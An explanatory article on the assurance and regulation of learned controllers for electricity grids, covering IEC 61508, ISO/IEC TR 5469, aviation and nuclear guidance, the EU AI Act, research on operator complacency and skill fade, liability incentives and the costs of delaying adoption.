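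Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the U.S. Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

### Why trained weights do not fit software safety standards

Engineers who want to use a learned controller for a safety function must satisfy standards written for conventional software. Because testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, IEC 61508 relies heavily on evidence about how a program was developed. Engineers write down the safety requirements, derive a design from them, write code for each part of the design and test at every stage. At the stricter integrity levels, they should be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

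Suppose a controller is required to order reserve power whenever a line is likely to exceed its limit within 15 minutes. In a conventional program, an engineer can point to the lines of code that do this, and a colleague can check them. In a neural network with 100,000 weights, the behaviour comes from all the weights together, so the colleague has no particular part to check.

Test coverage is also much less informative for neural networks than for conventional software. Safety engineers record how much of a program their tests have executed, because code that has never run may contain undiscovered errors. But the code that evaluates a neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so one test can execute nearly every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network will respond to other inputs.

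In reinforcement learning, the reward is the closest thing to a written requirement, and engineers can review it. But a reward only approximates what the designers want, and a reviewer can easily miss an omission, such as the lack of a voltage term in *RL2Grid*.

One table in IEC 61508 marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at integrity levels 2 to 4. People sometimes cite this as a ban on AI, but the entry concerns the use of AI to correct faults, and engineers may depart from a recommendation if they can justify doing so to their assessor. The greater obstacle is that engineers have no established way to produce the rest of the evidence the standard requires for a trained network.

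*Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, classifies AI partly by its relationship to the safety function. The grid examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the report.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible grid example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system while it runs | A network decides when to cut off customers to stop a collapse |
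| B | Used only to develop the safety system | A learned tool suggests relay settings, which engineers then fix |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A topology controller's mistakes cause relays to act more often |
| D | Separated well enough to have no effect | A demand forecast used only for monthly billing |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology using existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties a system needs and methods of achieving them. For Class III, engineers cannot yet identify such properties and methods. A small network with a proof covering all its inputs might belong in Class II, while a large policy trained by trial and error may well belong in Class III.

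A learned grid controller with conventional protection around it would usually be at level C, where most of the safety evidence has to come from the protection. But the controller can still increase the risk by triggering the protection too often. Suppose a protection system fails on one in 1,000 demands. If conventional operation needs it once every ten years, it fails when needed about once in 10,000 years. If a learned controller needs it once a week, the same protection fails about once in 19 years. IEC 61508 also treats a function that acts more than once a year as high-demand, so engineers would have to assess it by failures per hour.

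TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements against which an assessor could certify a product. A successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to provide them. In late 2024, ISO published PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Neither specification can supply missing evidence about a particular controller, but with agreed requirements, engineers would at least know what evidence an assessor would accept.

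### Aviation and nuclear regulators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than grid regulators in describing how engineers might assure a trained network. Its 2024 guidance covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with a person (Level 2), but not advanced automation (Level 3). Under it, engineers would define the conditions in which the system may operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and verify both the trained model and the version installed on the aircraft.

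Much of EASA's guidance would suit a grid operator, who could require a vendor to specify the topologies, demand and weather for which it had trained a controller. However, the guidance concentrated on systems that learn from existing data and left reinforcement learning for later. In reinforcement learning, a controller's actions determine much of its training data, so it is harder to show beforehand that the data cover the right conditions.

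In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguished "learned" systems, which stay fixed once in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. It considered learned systems much easier to assure, because engineers can test the exact version that will fly. Retraining a grid controller creates the same difficulty as a learning system, because the controller's test record applies to the version before retraining.

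Nuclear regulators also expect the plant around an AI system to limit the damage the system can do. In a 2024 joint paper, the American, British and Canadian regulators advised developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. They discussed designs in which conventional components constrain the AI system or take over from it. As a fallback, a nuclear plant can shut down its reactor and keep cooling it, an option that grid operators lack.

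### The EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains that a failure of such a system could endanger lives and seriously disrupt society. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document it, show that it is suitably accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate.

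It is less clear whether a learned grid controller counts as a safety component. The EU AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 include software that improves the efficiency of a household gas appliance, because its failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. By the same reasoning, a topology controller meant only to save money might qualify if its mistakes could black out a hospital.

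However, the gas appliance falls under the Act's rules on products. For infrastructure, the draft guidelines focus mainly on the provider's stated purpose, and *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category a "narrow gateway". The Act's recitals describe infrastructure safety components as protecting a system without being necessary for it to function. A learned safety filter fits this description better than the controller it supervises, so the law could conceivably apply to the filter but not the controller.

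The EU has also postponed these obligations through amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. For infrastructure systems, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of products covered by certain EU safety laws, it is now 2 August 2028. The amendments also take AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

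A system already in service before the high-risk obligations start falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An operator that installed a learned controller in November 2027 could therefore avoid those obligations as long as the design stayed substantially the same. It is unclear whether monthly retraining would count as a significant design change. Even for new systems, providers of infrastructure AI generally assess their own compliance, with no independent check required.

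### Security agencies' advice

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Its four principles are that owners should understand the risks of AI, establish that they have a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The guidance advises especially strongly against letting large language models make safety decisions.

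Owners can easily overlook the need to compare a learned controller with an ordinary feedback loop, which may do the job and be easier to check. This was the case for switching reactors in Spain. Learning is better suited to choosing among tens of thousands of substation arrangements.

The guidance is advisory and applies to every industry with such equipment, so it does not specify how quickly a grid operator should be able to take over. It warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they would need if it failed, which is a problem for nearly every organisation that names a person as the final safeguard.

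### Whether the person can take over

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes the difficulty of relying on people to take over from automation when something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. Automation also deprives those people of practice and of an up-to-date picture of the system.

A fair amount of experimental evidence supports this, though little of it comes from professional grid operators. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system to help them. When the expert system failed, people who had relied on it heavily were less aware of the situation and slower to decide. These effects were smaller in people who had kept more control over the decisions, which favours systems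 that recommend actions over systems that carry them out.

Over-trust is a separate problem, because a person may be able to take over but not notice the need to. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked volunteers to perform two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between higher and lower. They noticed nearly all of the failures when watching the automation was their only task.

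A control-room operator always has other work, and a good learned controller would fail far less often than the automation in that experiment. Both facts suggest that the operator would miss a larger share of failures. But trained professionals may do better than volunteers, and a grid has alarms that do not depend on anyone's attention.

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) provides the closest laboratory evidence to a control room. Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with a system that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Many did not fully check the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, and when the system gave a false one, those who had checked least were the most likely to follow it. People who had encountered rare system failures during training checked more carefully afterwards, though the training did not eliminate the problem.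 A utility could apply this result by occasionally giving trainees a wrong recommendation in the simulator.

Skills also fade unevenly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft handling were mostly intact, but they had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising failures. Those mental tasks resemble a grid operator's job much more than handling the controls does.

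Operators could quickly lose practice at handling overloads once a learned controller takes over most of them. Suppose a control room deals with 200 overloads a year and the controller handles 99% of them. The remaining two are probably the most difficult. If six crews share the shifts, each crew handles one about every three years. Simulator training can replace some of the lost practice if it includes the kinds of problem that the controller cannot solve.

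Engineers can also estimate how much safety a human check adds. When they add up layers of protection in the chemical industry, they usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by at most a factor of ten, and only if the operator has enough time to respond. If a learned system made one dangerous recommendation a month and operators caught nine out of ten, a dangerous action would get through every ten months on average. To reduce that to one in 100 years, operators would have to catch 1,199 out of every 1,200.

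A person with the final say is a useful safeguard but cannot make a mediocre controller very safe. That person helps most with slow decisions, such as a topology plan for the next day, and hardly at all in a collapse as fast as Spain's.

### Who answers for a blackout

One possible reason organisations insist on human oversight, even if it adds little safety, is that it keeps responsibility with somebody the law already recognises. According to Mondaq, people injured after a failure involving AI at a power plant might sue the vendor for a defective product or the plant's owner for negligent oversight, and a court might impose strict liability if the AI controlled safety-critical systems. Standard insurance may exclude the loss. NERC's rules also carry substantial penalties for unintentional violations, and it is unclear whether regulators would treat an AI system's decision like a person's.

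Incentives could therefore lead an operator to reject a controller that would benefit the public. Suppose the present system has a 2% chance each year of a blackout costing society 5 billion euros. A learned controller would reduce the chance to 1.5%, but a third of the remaining risk would come from the controller's mistakes. Society would gain, on average, 25 million euros a year from fewer blackouts and 10 million from lower running costs.

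Suppose the operator keeps 5% of the savings, or 500,000 euros a year. It pays nothing for a blackout that occurs while it follows accepted procedures, but 200 million euros for one that its new controller causes. With a 0.5% chance of such a blackout each year, this liability costs it an average of 1 million euros a year. The operator therefore loses 500,000 euros a year on average by adopting the controller, even though society gains 35 million.

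In the newspaper opinion column *Marquez Peterson puts hot potato in ACC's lap*, Rappaport argues that Arizona's utilities will resist using AI to get more from the existing grid because they earn a return of about 10% when they build more of it. The column exaggerates, but investor-owned utilities do generally earn a regulated return on their investments. The argument applies less well to organisations such as PJM and ERCOT, which run grids without owning the lines.

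The incentive explanation and the technical one are hard to separate. Google and the chemical plant in Yokkaichi both adopted learned controllers, which fits the incentive explanation because they kept the savings and would have borne much of the losses from a failure. But both also had a conventional system to fall back on, as the technical explanation requires. Fear of blame does not stop grid operators from automating in general, since they have accepted plenty of conventional automation, including protection schemes that disconnect customers without human approval.

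In the example, the operator also has to believe that the controller would reduce the risk to 1.5%, and nobody can yet measure such a figure. A regulator could remove the incentive problem by letting operators keep more of the savings, or by protecting those who followed an approved testing procedure, but operators would still need a way to tell a good controller from a bad one. If regulators offered that protection before a sound testing procedure existed, they might only encourage operators to take risks that the public would bear.

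### The costs of caution

The main argument for moving faster is that the grid is getting harder to run by hand. In the area served by the Virginia utility Dominion, the number of warnings that ordinary remedies might not be enough after an equipment loss rose from eight in 2023 to 172 in 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Dominion puts Virginia grid utilization at 41% in filing* (2026), they lasted a total of 2,530 hours and were concentrated around data centres. Dominion noted that the warnings do not mean its equipment is overloaded in normal conditions, but its margins are shrinking.

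Utilities also expect far more demand. The head of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, forecasts that its customers' electricity use will double in five to ten years, Utility Dive reports. She said the company could limit the growth in peak demand to 10% by using AI to coordinate equipment such as home batteries and car chargers. The company's projection has not yet been confirmed, but it suggests how much new construction utilities hope to avoid.

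*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), which surveyed 110 experts and has a co-author at RTE, concludes that operators need to change how they organise research and development so that they can develop AI faster without lowering the quality of testing or safety. If that is right, some of the present delay does not improve safety.

Waiting for statistical proof could also lead to more blackouts. Suppose the present system causes a major blackout every 30 years on average and a learned controller would cause one every 40 years. Showing that the controller is no worse would take 90 years of operation without a blackout. Over 90 years, the present system would cause three blackouts on average and the controller 2.25, so waiting would add 0.75 blackouts. But if the controller would cause one every 20 years, using it for those 90 years would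 add 1.5 blackouts. If these were the only two possibilities and the choice had to last the whole period, an operator should adopt the controller if the operator was more than two-thirds sure that the 40-year figure was right.

Operators can get part of the benefit without committing for 90 years by using a controller only for advice, as long as they have time to check each recommendation. But their workload is already growing, so they may lose that time before anyone has shown that a controller can safely act alone.

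An operator could prepare for that by running a learned system alongside its staff during warnings like Dominion's. With 172 of them in a year, it could compare the system's proposals with what staff did, and simulate how each would have worked if more equipment had been lost, without waiting for a blackout.
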